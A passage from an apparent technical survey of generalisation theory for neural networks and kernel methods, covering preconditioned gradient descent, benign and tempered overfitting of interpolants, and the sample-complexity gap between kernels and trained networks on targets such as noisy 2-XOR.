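| Zhou and colleagues | L layers, ReLU | n^1.05 stochastic steps | L²⁰n^7.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | L layers, smooth | n^0.53 steps of gradient descent | Cᴸd·n^2.6 |

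Depth does not improve the exponent. Yang and Li note that their two-layer network has the same rate as deeper networks under the same assumptions, with a much smaller width.

### Does preconditioning beat the kernel rate?

Yang and Li (2024), in *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space by Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, claim a rate sharper than the standard kernel rate for a two-layer ReLU network. They use preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix before taking the step. Their matrix changes the kernel that governs training. The eigenfunctions stay the same, but each eigenvalue λⱼ becomes λⱼ^(2β), where β is at least 3/2. The squared error is then of order

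n^(−2βd/(2βd+d−1)).

In five dimensions with β = 3/2, the exponent is 0.79, compared with 0.56 for plain gradient descent with a target of finite norm. At 10,000 examples, these exponents give errors of order 0.0007 and 0.006, respectively.

The comparison mixes two classes of targets. The better exponent requires the target to satisfy the source condition with β = 3/2, which is much stricter than finite norm. For such a target, the general formula 2β/(2β + p) also gives 0.79. Plain gradient descent reaches this exponent too, as Yang and Li acknowledge by listing a 2024 result by Li and colleagues. The remaining difference is a factor of log²(1/δ) in the older bound, which is about 9 for a failure probability δ of 0.05. The lower bound on the exponent holds for every method on the same targets, so no preconditioner can improve the exponent.

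The method also requires inputs spread evenly over the sphere, and its matrix depends on β, so the user has to know how smooth the target is. Building the matrix takes a separate sample of unlabelled inputs. In the five-dimensional example, this sample has to be of order n^3.2, or about 4 × 10¹² inputs for 10,000 training examples. Training still has to stop early, and it takes longer because raising small eigenvalues to a power makes them smaller. Ignoring constants, the preconditioned method needs about 1,400 steps in this example, compared with about 11 for plain gradient descent.

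In simulations with 100 to 1,000 examples in 50 dimensions, preconditioning gave a lower test loss than plain gradient descent at every sample size. The target was linear with a mean square of 0.02, and the noise variance was 1. Even a least-squares fit of a linear function to 1,000 examples would have an expected squared error of about 0.05, worse than the 0.02 from always predicting zero. The setting therefore favours any method that strongly suppresses everything except the leading eigenfunctions. The simulations do support the stopping rule. The test loss fell and then rose as the network fitted the noise, and the best stopping step stayed between 1.07 and 1.70 times the predicted power of n.

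## Fitting noisy labels exactly

Early stopping and averaging leave most of the noise unfitted, but many practitioners train until the network reproduces every label, including the wrong ones. The label complexity then poorly predicts the test error, which depends on the kernel's eigenvalues and the input dimension.

### How much of the error comes from the noise

The minimum-norm interpolant is linear in the labels. Its prediction at a new input x is

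Σ wᵢ(x)yᵢ, with w(x) = H⁻¹h(x),

where h(x) lists the kernel values between x and the n training inputs. For noisy labels yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + ξᵢ, the expected squared error has two parts. The target part is the error that the interpolant would make with noise-free labels, which shrinks like 1/n or faster for a fixed target of finite norm. The noise part is

σ² · (average over x of Σ wᵢ(x)²).

At a training input, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so their squares add up to 1. For the noise part to vanish, the weights at almost every other input must be spread over many examples, so the predictions must change abruptly near each training input.

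With the kernel min(x, x′), the interpolant joins neighbouring data points by straight lines, so at a fraction u of the way between two points it weights their labels by 1 − u and u. The average of (1 − u)² + u² over u is 2/3, so label noise of variance σ² adds about 2σ²/3 to the expected squared error, however many examples there are.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by the limit of their expected loss as the sample size n grows and the labels are noisy. Overfitting is benign if the loss tends to the smallest possible value, tempered if it tends to a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. In classification with K classes, overfitting is catastrophic if the error rate tends to 1 − 1/K, the rate for random guessing. Straight-line interpolation is tempered, because its expected squared error on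 new noisy labels tends to 5σ²/3, while the best possible value is the noise variance σ².

### Two effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm interpolant of a linear model overfits benignly. In their model the feature vector has independent components along the eigenvectors of its covariance, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which play the role of the kernel's eigenvalues. Two effective ranks describe the variances that remain after the first k:

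rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with all sums over i > k.

If the remaining variances consist of p equal values, both ranks are p. If they fall quickly, both are much smaller than the number of directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. Then the noise part is, up to constants and a factor log(1/δ) in the upper bound,

σ² (k*/n + n/R), where R is Rₖ at k = k*.

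The upper and lower bounds have the same form, so the formula shows exactly when the noise does no harm. If k* is larger than a fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². When r₀ is below n, the part of the excess risk that comes from the target is at most of order ‖θ*‖²λ₁√(r₀/n), where θ* is the best weight vector.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the directions beyond the first k are numerous and similar in size, and let s be the sum of their variances. Their contributions to the Gram matrix add up to about s on the diagonal and nearly cancel off the diagonal, so together they add about s times the identity. The fit along the first k directions is then ridge regression with penalty s, and estimating its k coefficients adds the usual σ²k/n to the error.

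The weak directions fit the noise that the strong ones leave unfitted. The squared weight along direction i is about σ²nλᵢ/s² in expectation, and it adds λᵢ times that to the expected squared error of a new prediction. Summing σ²nλᵢ²/s² over the weak directions gives a total of about σ²n/Rₖ.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions whose variances add up to 10. Leaving out constants, the noise part of the error is σ²(0.01 + 0.01). The total variance of the weak directions acts as a penalty of 10, which shrinks the strong components by a factor of 1000/1010, so the target loses almost nothing. With only 10,000 weak directions and the same total variance, the noise part rises to about 0.11σ².

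Weak directions alone are not enough for an interpolant to generalise well. If the features are Gaussian and all p directions have equal variance, the noise part of the error is σ²n/(p − n − 1). At p = 100n this is small, about 0.01σ², but the interpolant captures only n/p, or 1%, of the target's mean square. When p is barely above n, the noise part is very large, for example 1,000σ² with 1,000 examples and 1,002 directions.

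### Spectra that are benign and spectra that are not

If the eigenvalues fall like i⁻², their sum beyond k is about 1/k, so rₖ is about k and first reaches bn at k* ≈ bn. Since k* is proportional to n, the excess risk never falls below a constant times σ². For i⁻ᵗ with any t > 1, rₖ is about k/(t − 1), so k* is about (t − 1)bn. This is still proportional to n, though the factor t − 1 is small when t is close to 1.

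If the eigenvalues fall like 1/(i ln² i), they fall just fast enough for their sum to be finite. The sum beyond k is about 1/ln k, so rₖ is about k ln k and k* is about bn/ln n. Both terms of the formula are then of order 1/ln n, so overfitting is benign, but halving the noise part requires squaring the sample size. The noise part is of order 0.11σ² at 10,000 examples and 0.054σ² at 100 million. Bartlett and colleagues proved that among spectra of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign.

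Benign overfitting is much easier if the number of directions is finite and grows with the sample size. Suppose the eigenvalues fall exponentially and each of p directions has a small extra variance ε. With p = n² and ε = 1/n², the noise part is of order σ² ln(n)/n, nearly the fast rate, even though the model fits every noisy label. For 10,000 examples, this requires 100 million directions.

Bartlett and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply to the neural tangent kernel, because its features do not have independent components.

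### A large norm and a small error

The norm of an interpolant of noisy labels grows like √n, which seems to rule out any explanation based on small norms. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, showed that the norm still explains benign overfitting in linear regression with Gaussian features. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most B that fits all the labels exactly has an expected squared error on new labels of at most

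(1 + γ′) B²T/n,

where T is the sum of all the variances and γ′ shrinks like n^(−1/4). The length B must be at least ‖θ*‖.

The theorem of Srebro and colleagues gives nearly the same expression, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. These don't matter for noise-free labels, where the bound still goes to zero. With noisy labels the lowest possible error is σ², so a bound that is too large by a factor of 2 cannot show that an interpolant's error approaches σ².

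Koehler and colleagues also bound the length of the minimum-norm interpolant by about ‖θ*‖ + σ√(n/s), where s is again the total variance of the weak directions. Using s in place of T, as a sharper version of the theorem allows, gives

(σ + ‖θ*‖√(s/n))².

This tends to σ² if s/n tends to zero. In the example with s = 10, n = 1,000 and σ = ‖θ*‖ = 1, it is 1.21, while the best possible value is 1.

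The same arithmetic explains the minimum of 2σ²n for the label complexity of noise under the ReLU kernel. The feature vectors have squared length 1/2, so B²T/n is at least 2σ²n · ½ / n = σ², which is the unavoidable loss. Only label complexity above the minimum therefore indicates harm from fitting the noise. This is only an analogy, because the ReLU kernel's features are not Gaussian.

The bound covers every interpolant of length at most B, so training does not have to find the shortest one exactly. But for an interpolant 10% longer than the shortest, the guarantee weakens to about 1.21σ² and no longer tends to the optimum. Earlier work showed that bounds covering all predictors of a given norm fail in such problems. Koehler and colleagues avoid this failure by considering only predictors with zero training error.

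Not every optimiser favours the shortest weight vector. Koehler and colleagues extended their theorem to any norm, still assuming Gaussian features. For the ℓ₁ norm, the sum of absolute weights, they proved that overfitting is benign when the number of features grows faster than exponentially with n.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, dropped the Gaussian assumption but still required independent components with light tails. They proved benign overfitting for every ℓₚ norm with p > 1, provided there are enough weak features of small enough variance. For the ℓ₂ norm, their conditions match those of Bartlett and colleagues. For the ℓ_∞ norm, which the optimiser Adam favours in various regimes, the weak features must have far smaller variances. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak features, each variance must be well below 10⁻⁷, compared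 with 10⁻² for ℓ₂.

The result fails for ℓ₁. With features that take only two values, s and −s, and suitable light-tailed noise, the excess risk grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. With Gaussian features, the ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the residuals depends on their Euclidean length. If the features are ±s and every pattern of signs occurs among them, the norm needed is the largest residual divided by s, so one outlier determines it. The earlier ℓ₁ result therefore depended on the Gaussian assumption.

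### Smooth kernels in a fixed dimension

Kernels on inputs of fixed dimension usually have eigenvalues that decay as a power law, i⁻ᵗ. Mallinar and colleagues modelled the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables and found that the noise part tends to (t − 1)σ². For the ReLU kernel with bias terms on a sphere in d dimensions, t − 1 is 1/(d − 1).

| Kernel and inputs | t | Limit of the noise part |
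| --- | --- | --- |
| min(x, x′), one dimension | 2 | 1.00σ² |
| ReLU kernel, d = 3 | 1.5 | 0.50σ² |
| ReLU kernel, d = 10 | 1.11 | 0.11σ² |
| ReLU kernel, d = 784 | 1.0013 | 0.0013σ² |

All of these are tempered, but the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, is catastrophic. The Gaussian approximation is not exact, since the true limit for min(x, x′) is 0.67σ², but it correctly classifies that kernel as tempered.

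Rigorous proofs for actual kernels came one family at a time. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) studied the kernel e^(−c‖x−x′‖) in a fixed odd dimension d, with label noise of ±1. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/√n) over n samples, the interpolant's squared error exceeds a positive constant for every c at once, so choosing c after seeing the data doesn't make the interpolant consistent.

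The proof treats small and large c separately. Most training inputs are about n^(−1/d) from their nearest neighbour. If c is at most of order n^(1/d), the kernel norm limits how quickly the interpolant can change. The interpolant misses the target by exactly 1 at each training input, and its error shrinks only over a distance of order n^(−1/d), so it is wrong on a constant fraction of the space. If c is larger, the interpolant consists of narrow peaks and is too small between them to match the target.

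*On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit, 2022) extended the conclusion to a broad class of kernels that depend only on x − x′, including the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels. The result again holds for any bandwidth, and the target can be any nonzero function of finite norm. The inputs lie on an evenly spaced grid on a circle, or on a product of circles, which allows exact formulas for the error but is less realistic than random inputs.

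Neither result covers the neural tangent kernel. Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel Interpolation Generalizes Poorly*, included it by assuming only four things:

- The eigenvalues fall like i⁻ᵗ for some t > 1.
- The eigenfunctions are not too concentrated in any region, in the sense that the kernel's embedding index equals 1/t.
- The kernel is Hölder continuous, which rules out jumps.
- The noise variance is at least σ² everywhere.

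Then for any ε > 0 the expected squared error is at least

cσ²n^(−ε)

with high probability, once n is large enough. Even for a million examples and ε = 0.01, n^(−ε) is still 0.87.

The proof uses the fact that removing a ridge penalty λ can only increase the noise part. With the penalty, the noise part is of order σ²λ^(−1/t)/n, like the variance from early stopping. Earlier work had established this formula only for λ above about n^(−1/2). Li and colleagues proved it for λ down to nearly n⁻ᵗ, where the noise part barely shrinks as n grows.

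The theorem rules out every power rate, but as Li and colleagues note, it does not prove inconsistency, because an error that falls like 1/ln n would satisfy it. They apply the theorem to two-layer ReLU networks with both layers trained on inputs spread evenly over a sphere. If such a network is wide enough and training continues until it fits the noise, it is close to the kernel interpolant and has the same poor error.

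Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, removed the continuity condition and measured the error in the stronger norms ‖·‖ₛ of the source condition, which give the root-mean-square error at s = 0 and the kernel norm at s = 1. Under the same condition on the eigenfunctions, the squared error in this norm grows at least like n^(st), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, for every s between 0 and 1. For t = 2 and s = 0.1 that is n^0.2. The interpolant's slopes are not close to the target's, even where its values are close on average.

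The proofs so far concern the exact minimum-norm interpolant of a kernel. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, show that neither the kernel nor exact minimisation is essential. They measure smoothness by the size of all derivatives up to order k, averaging their p-th powers for any p ≥ 1. Only p = 2 corresponds to a kernel. If k lies between d/p and 1.5d/p, every exact fit whose norm is at most G times the minimum has an excess risk of at least

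C · G^(−pd/(kp−d)),

where C does not depend on n. The result covers random inputs and many loss functions. For p = 2 the range of k is the one that Buchholz had covered in 2022 for exact minimum-norm fits. In three dimensions with k = p = 2, an interpolant of twice the minimum norm has a lower bound 64 times smaller, but still positive. Benign overfitting in a fixed dimension would therefore need a norm that exceeds the minimum by an ever larger factor.

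### Interpolating with spikes

*Mind the spikes* (2023) finds interpolants that satisfy this requirement. It proves that in a fixed dimension, benign overfitting is possible if and only if the predictor's derivatives are large enough. It achieves the optimal rate with a sequence of kernels that each combine a smooth part and a spike.

Suppose such a kernel is the sum of a smooth kernel K and a second kernel that equals ρ when x = x′ and drops to almost zero within a distance w. If w is much smaller than the gaps between training inputs, the Gram matrix is K + ρI, where K now denotes the smooth kernel's Gram matrix. The coefficients are (K + ρI)⁻¹y, the same as in ridge regression with penalty ρ. Away from the training inputs, the prediction is the ridge prediction. At each training input, a spike of width w adds the difference between the ridge prediction and the noisy label.

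The spikes add almost nothing to the prediction error because they cover almost none of the input space. With 1,000 examples in one dimension, spikes of height about σ and half-width w cover at most a share 2,000w of the unit interval. Keeping their contribution to the squared error below 0.001σ² requires w below 0.0000005, which means slopes of at least about two million times σ. The narrow kernel acts as a ridge penalty, as the many weak directions in linear regression do together. The good predictions come entirely from that penalty, and fitting the noise does not improve them.

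*Mind the spikes* extends the results to wide networks through the neural tangent kernel. In its experiments, networks built this way fitted noisy labels and still predicted well on low-dimensional data.

### Inputs whose dimension grows with the sample

An ordinary smooth kernel can overfit benignly if the input dimension d grows along with n. Zhang, Lu and Lin (2024), in *The Phase Diagram of Kernel Interpolation in Large Dimensions*, let n grow like dᵃ for a fixed a > 0, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a kernel that depends only on x·x′. Let k be the whole part of a. The noise part is then of order

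σ² (dᵏ/n + n/dᵏ⁺¹).

This has the same form as Bartlett and colleagues' formula. The polynomials of degree up to k have about dᵏ independent directions, which the sample can determine. Those of degree k + 1 have about dᵏ⁺¹ directions of equal eigenvalue. The fitted noise spreads across these, so it has little effect on predictions. The table omits constants and sets d = 784.

| Examples n | Exponent a | Noise part |
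| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 0.5 | 0.07σ² |
| 784 | 1 | σ² |
| 21,952 | 1.5 | 0.07σ² |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 0.11σ² |
| 614,656 | 2 | σ² |

More data can therefore make the predictions worse. When n is close to a whole power of d, the number of directions of one degree is comparable to the number of examples, and interpolation is inconsistent. Between those points the noise part tends to zero as d grows, but its decay in n is slower at higher degrees. At n = d^(k+½), it falls like n^(−1/(2k+1)).

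The target part is of order d^(−(k+1)s) in the cases that matter, where s is the exponent of the source condition and the corresponding norm stays bounded as d grows. Interpolation is consistent if s is positive and a is not a whole number. It also reaches the optimal rate when a is at most ½, with no upper limit on s. For larger a, it reaches that rate if s is at most a threshold that depends on a and is never above ½.

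A target of bounded kernel norm has s = 1, so interpolation is rate-optimal for it only when n is at most of order √d, or about 28 examples in 784 dimensions. At 21,952 examples interpolation is still consistent in the limit, but predicting the average label everywhere does better. Every eigenvalue in this setting except that of the constant function is at most of order 1/d, so a bounded norm limits the mean square of the target's deviation from its average to order 1/d, about 0.0013. Predicting the average label has an error of that size, while noise alone gives the interpolant an error of 0.07σ².

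### Flipped labels and deep networks

Classification can tolerate noise that would spoil a regression. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, studied deep ReLU networks on two well-separated clusters, one per class, with a share η of the labels flipped. They assume that the neural tangent kernel is larger on average for two inputs of the same class than for two of different classes, by at least an amount C. On MNIST digits, average kernel values were usually larger within a digit than between digits. After one pass of stochastic gradient descent with step size α, the error rate on new noisy labels is at most

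η + exp(−c(nα(1 − 2η)C/Lip)²),

where Lip measures how fast the trained network's output can change and c depends on the shape of the clusters. The first term is the rate at which a perfect classifier would disagree with the noisy labels.

We can interpret the exponent by treating each training example as casting a vote at a new input, weighted by the kernel. Votes from the correct class outweigh the others by C on average, and flipped labels multiply this advantage by 1 − 2η. The total advantage grows in proportion to n, so a minority of wrong labels cannot reverse it.

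This bound applies to the network after a single pass, and that network may not fit the flipped labels. Zhu and colleagues prove separately that training can make the loss on noisy labels arbitrarily small, and they conclude from the two results that overfitting is benign. The conclusion would be firmer if one theorem proved both results for the same network at the same point in training. In regression, they show that the excess risk converges to a constant determined by the label noise and the random initialisation, and they call this benign too. Under the definitions of Mallinar and colleagues, overfitting would be tempered if that constant is positive.

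Mallinar and colleagues flipped a share of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional image network, to tell animals from vehicles until it fit those labels exactly. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Straight-line interpolation in one dimension behaves similarly. If a share q of the labels is flipped, it misclassifies a share q of clean test points at any sample size. On a two-class version of MNIST, the same fully connected network was benign after one pass through the data and tempered after training to an exact fit.

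## Targets with a large kernel norm

Both label noise and the target itself can cause a high label complexity. A noise-free target can have a large kernel norm even when a network with a few neurons represents it exactly. On such targets, a trained network can learn from far fewer examples than the kernel method needs.

### A label that depends on two coordinates

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed the standard example in *Regularization Matters*, and later papers call it noisy 2-XOR. An input has d coordinates. The first two are equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The label is +1 if the first coordinate is nonzero and −1 if the second is. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs, independent of the label. Dividing each input by √(d − 1) gives it length 1. There are 2ᵈ possible inputs, all equally likely.

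No linear function separates the classes. For any fixed noise coordinates, the two inputs labelled +1 have the same average as the two labelled −1. Four ReLU neurons are enough, because

|x₁| − |x₂| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) − max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

is positive on one class and negative on the other.

This target has a large kernel norm. On these inputs the label equals (d − 1)(x₁² − x₂²). The factor d − 1 is needed because a squared coordinate of a unit-length input is only 1/(d − 1). The ReLU kernel contains the term t²/2π, so the target's squared norm is at most 2π · 2(d − 1)² = 4π(d − 1)². For d = 50 this bound is about 30,000, compared with 4 for a linear target with ‖β‖ = 1.

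### A separating function with margin of order 1/d

Ji and Telgarsky constructed a function that separates the two classes in the sense their margin theorem requires. They assign a displacement v(w) of length 1 to every starting weight vector w, according to which of its first two coordinates is larger in size:

- If |w₁| is larger, v(w) points along the first axis, in the direction of the sign of w₁.
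- If |w₂| is larger, v(w) points along the second axis, against the sign of w₂.

The output at x is the average of v(w)·x over the neurons active on x. Take an input with x₁ = 1/√(d − 1), x₂ = 0 and label +1. Neurons displaced along the second axis contribute nothing. The rest come in pairs that differ only in the signs of w₁ and w₂, and the two members of a pair contribute +1/√(d − 1) and −1/√(d − 1) when active. The noise coordinates usually determine whether a neuron is active, so in most cases both members are active or neither is, and the pair contributes nothing. The member with the positive contribution is active alone only when the noise part of w·x is smaller in magnitude than |w₁|/√(d − 1), which happens with probability about 0.8|w₁|/√d.

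The margin is therefore of order (1/√d) · (1/√d) = 1/d. One factor comes from the small size of the signal coordinate and the other from how rarely that coordinate determines whether a neuron is active. Ji and Telgarsky prove a margin of at least 1/(60d) for every d ≥ 3. Computing the average gives about 0.225/d for large d, so their constant is about 13 times too small.

This margin is still much larger than the one for random labels. With d = 20 there are about a million inputs, and the margin on all of them is about 0.012. With probability 0.9, random labels on the same inputs would have a margin of at most 0.0022.

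### About d² examples for the kernel

The kernel classifier's error rate is of order 1/(γ²n) with γ of order 1/d, so it needs about d² examples, up to logarithms, to reach any fixed accuracy. The label complexity also gives d² scaling. The squared error of the minimum-norm interpolant, averaged over sample sizes, is at most ‖f*‖²/(2n) = 2π(d − 1)²/n, and the misclassification rate is no larger than the squared error. For d = 50, this bound falls to 0.1 at about 150,000 examples.

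Wei and colleagues proved that no better analysis can lower the order of these upper bounds. For n ≤ d² examples, with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵, every function of the form Σ βᵢK(x, xᵢ) misclassifies at least a constant fraction of new inputs. Here K is the kernel of a network with both layers trained, at any relative scale of the two layers. The coefficients βᵢ are arbitrary, so early stopping, a penalty or a different loss doesn't help.

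The proof shows that, with so few examples, any such function has to rely heavily on the kernel's random features, which together can fit the training data but predict badly. A small margin is not enough to prove this result, because it only makes an upper bound large.

A counting argument roughly explains the d². The ReLU kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so x₁² − x₂² is no easier to learn with it than any other quadratic function of the same form. There are about d²/2 independent quadratic functions, and the sample must be large enough to distinguish them.

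The random neurons of a finite network near initialisation may also fail to separate the classes. On four inputs that share their noise coordinates, a neuron whose noise part outweighs both |w₁| and |w₂| is active on all four or on none. Its gradient is then linear in x on these inputs, and linear functions cannot separate them. Ji and Telgarsky show that if the width is at most √(d − 2)/4, all neurons are of this kind with probability at least 1/2. In 10,002 dimensions, for example, a network with 25 random neurons can fail even though four well-placed neurons are enough to separate the classes.

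### Order d examples for a network

Wei and colleagues compared the kernel with the two-layer network that minimises the logistic loss plus a small penalty on the squared weights. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the network's margin, measured after scaling its weights to total length 1, approaches the largest margin that any such network can reach.

That margin has a simple lower bound on the unscaled inputs, whose coordinates are 0 and ±1. If each of the four neurons has a quarter of the squared length, split equally between its input and output weights, then each contributes 1/8 when active, and the network outputs exactly ±1/8 for every d. The standard margin bound is the input length, √(d − 1), divided by the margin and by √n. The error rate is therefore at most of order √(d/n), and order d examples are enough for any fixed accuracy.

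The network's advantage over the kernel is clear at moderate accuracy and less clear at high accuracy. The network's bound requires d/ε² examples to reach error ε, which is a slow rate, while the kernel's requires d²/ε. The kernel's bound is smaller once ε falls below 1/d. The slow rate probably comes from the proof, since the classes are perfectly separable.

The theorem applies to the global minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not find. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches a near-minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The noise consists of re-initialising a tiny fraction of the neurons at every step. The proof assumes a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

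*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) removed most of these reservations for a closely related problem. The inputs are vectors of d random signs, and the label is −xᵢxⱼ for two unknown coordinates. Rotating the first two coordinates of noisy 2-XOR by 45 degrees gives the same problem, apart from the sign of the label and a factor of √2 in signal size. Glasgow proved that ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent, training both layers of a ReLU network on the logistic loss, reaches an error that tends to zero with d · polylog(d) examples.

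### How moving weights change the kernel

In Glasgow's proof, training has two phases. In the first, the network's weights are small and many neurons evolve independently, with some turning towards the informative coordinates. In the second, the network maintains and balances these features. Only a small fraction of neurons has to learn them, because the output weights of those neurons grow at the same time and amplify the features.

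In noisy 2-XOR, suppose training has turned the neurons to point along the first two axes, with a quarter of them in each of the four directions. On an input with x₁ = 1/√(d − 1), only the quarter pointing along the positive first axis is active, whatever the noise coordinates are. Lengthening those neurons raises the output by (1/4) · 1/√(d − 1), so the margin γ under the new kernel is 1/(4√(d − 1)). The number of examples needed depends on 1/γ², which falls from about 20d² to 16(d − 1), or from about 46,000 to 784 when d = 50.

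Theorems about fixed kernels do not cover this improvement, because the new kernel depends on the training labels. In their review of kernel theories, Li and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis in which Gavrilopoulos and colleagues train the first layer, then apply kernel ridge regression with the kernel that this layer defines.

Whether the weights move this far depends on the training set-up. In the kernel regime each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m, far too little to change its direction. Weight decay makes the neurons move further because it keeps shrinking the random starting weights, while the gradient sustains only the directions that help to fit the data.

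Wei and colleagues tested this on 200 training examples in 20 dimensions, labelled by a network with 10 hidden neurons. They trained from the same large random weights for 20,000 steps, with and without a penalty of 0.0005, and averaged over 20 trials. Without the penalty, few neurons switched on or off, as in the kernel regime. With the penalty, the weights moved further, and the margin and test accuracy were higher. El Khoury and colleagues, whose theorems use the kernel regime, also report synthetic experiments in which leaving that regime improved performance, depending on the initialisation.

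### Polynomials in high dimension

The counting argument for quadratic functions extends to higher degrees. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) studied inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples n lies between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, and not too close to either, no kernel method whose kernel depends only on angles can achieve lower error than the best polynomial of degree l. Kernel ridge regression reaches that error, even with a vanishing penalty.

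The result also holds for the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth, since that kernel is unchanged by rotations. It gives the error on each target separately, whereas the lower bounds behind minimax rates only guarantee that some target in a class is hard to learn.

The same paper shows how width limits the fit when the number of examples is infinite. With N random neurons between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹, training only the output weights fits the best polynomial of degree l. Linearised training of the input weights fits degree l + 1, because it has Nd adjustable weights instead of N. In both cases the number of trained weights has to exceed the number of coefficients in the polynomial. The table gives the order of magnitude of the thresholds for d = 100.

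| Degree of the target | Examples, any rotation-invariant kernel | Neurons, output weights only | Neurons, linearised input weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Simulations agreed with this at much smaller sizes. The target was either a quadratic, the sum of squares of half the coordinates minus that of the other half, or the cubic Σ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ). The activation was a ReLU shifted by 0.5, which has the odd-degree components that the plain ReLU lacks. Training only the output weights did no better on the quadratic than predicting a constant, in dimensions from 20 to 100. The linearised network learned the quadratic but not the cubic, in 30 and 50 dimensions.

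A two-layer network with about d neurons can closely represent both targets. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this for the cubic by placing every neuron along a coordinate axis and fitting only the output weights. Because that placement uses knowledge of the target, the test shows that good networks exist but not whether training finds them.

Real data can be much easier to learn than these counts suggest. A quadratic target in 784 dimensions would need about 615,000 examples, but Zhang and colleagues fitted a plain kernel method to MNIST's 60,000 training images and it misclassified only 1.2% of test digits. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the images are far from evenly spread over a sphere.

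### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, chose an even simpler target, a single neuron max(0, w*·x + b*) with Gaussian inputs. They fit it with a random-feature model Σ uᵢfᵢ(x), which has r features and trained weights uᵢ. For a suitable w* of length d² and a suitable b*, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

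r · maxᵢ |uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight is exponential in the dimension. For features computed from a random linear map of the input, as in an ordinary network, this holds for every direction of w*.

Gradient methods learn single neurons easily, at least when there is no bias b*. Such a target also has a small Barron norm relative to its size, because this norm depends on the neurons needed to represent the function, and here there is only one.

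However, the theorem's accuracy requirement is strict. In 100 dimensions, w*·x has a standard deviation of 10,000, and the fit has to be within about 0.14 on average. As Wei and colleagues point out, the result also bounds the size of the model, not the number of examples. Their own lower bound for noisy 2-XOR holds even at infinite width.

Yehudai and Shamir also prove that networks close to their random features learn polynomials of bounded degree. This is compatible with their negative result because a low-degree polynomial cannot approximate a neuron with large weights. The positive result assumes impractically wide networks, with more than 10¹⁰⁰ neurons for quadratic targets in ten dimensions.

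### Targets built by composition

In these examples the kernel's disadvantage grows with the input dimension. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, instead keep the inputs on a circle and compare two measures of the same target as it gets deeper.

Targets with more high-frequency content have a larger kernel norm. On a circle, the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is of order D²/k², where D is the depth of the kernel. The squared kernel norm is therefore of order 1/D² times the target's mean squared slope. Depth changes only the factor D², so a deeper kernel is no better at high frequencies relative to low ones.

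Architectural complexity measures the size of a network that computes the target, here a chain of L small ReLU networks with at most w neurons each. The variation norm of each small network is essentially the sum over its neurons of |input weight| · |output weight|, and these norms sum to at most R. If the noise variance is of order R², the best possible method for learning the target from n samples has a worst-case squared error between order Lw²R²/n and order L²w²R²/n, up to logarithmic factors.

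Their main theorem divides the kernel's cost by this floor. If a share δ of the target's mean square lies at frequency k*, the kernel needs more examples than the best method by a factor of at least order

δ k*² ‖f*‖² / (D²L²w²R²),

up to logarithms, where ‖f*‖² here is the integral of the squared target over the circle. The factor is large when a small network produces a rapidly oscillating function.

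A sawtooth function has a large kernel norm. It can be built from the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval, falls back to 0 on the second, and can be computed by two neurons. Applying the tent function L times gives a wave with 2^(L−1) peaks. Each application adds 6 to the variation norm, so L²w²R² is 144L⁴, while the mean squared slope is of order 4ᴸ. The paper concludes that the kernel needs order 4ᴸ examples and the best method needs at most order L⁴. Ignoring constant factors, at 12 layers these are about 17 million and 21,000 examples, a ratio of about 810.

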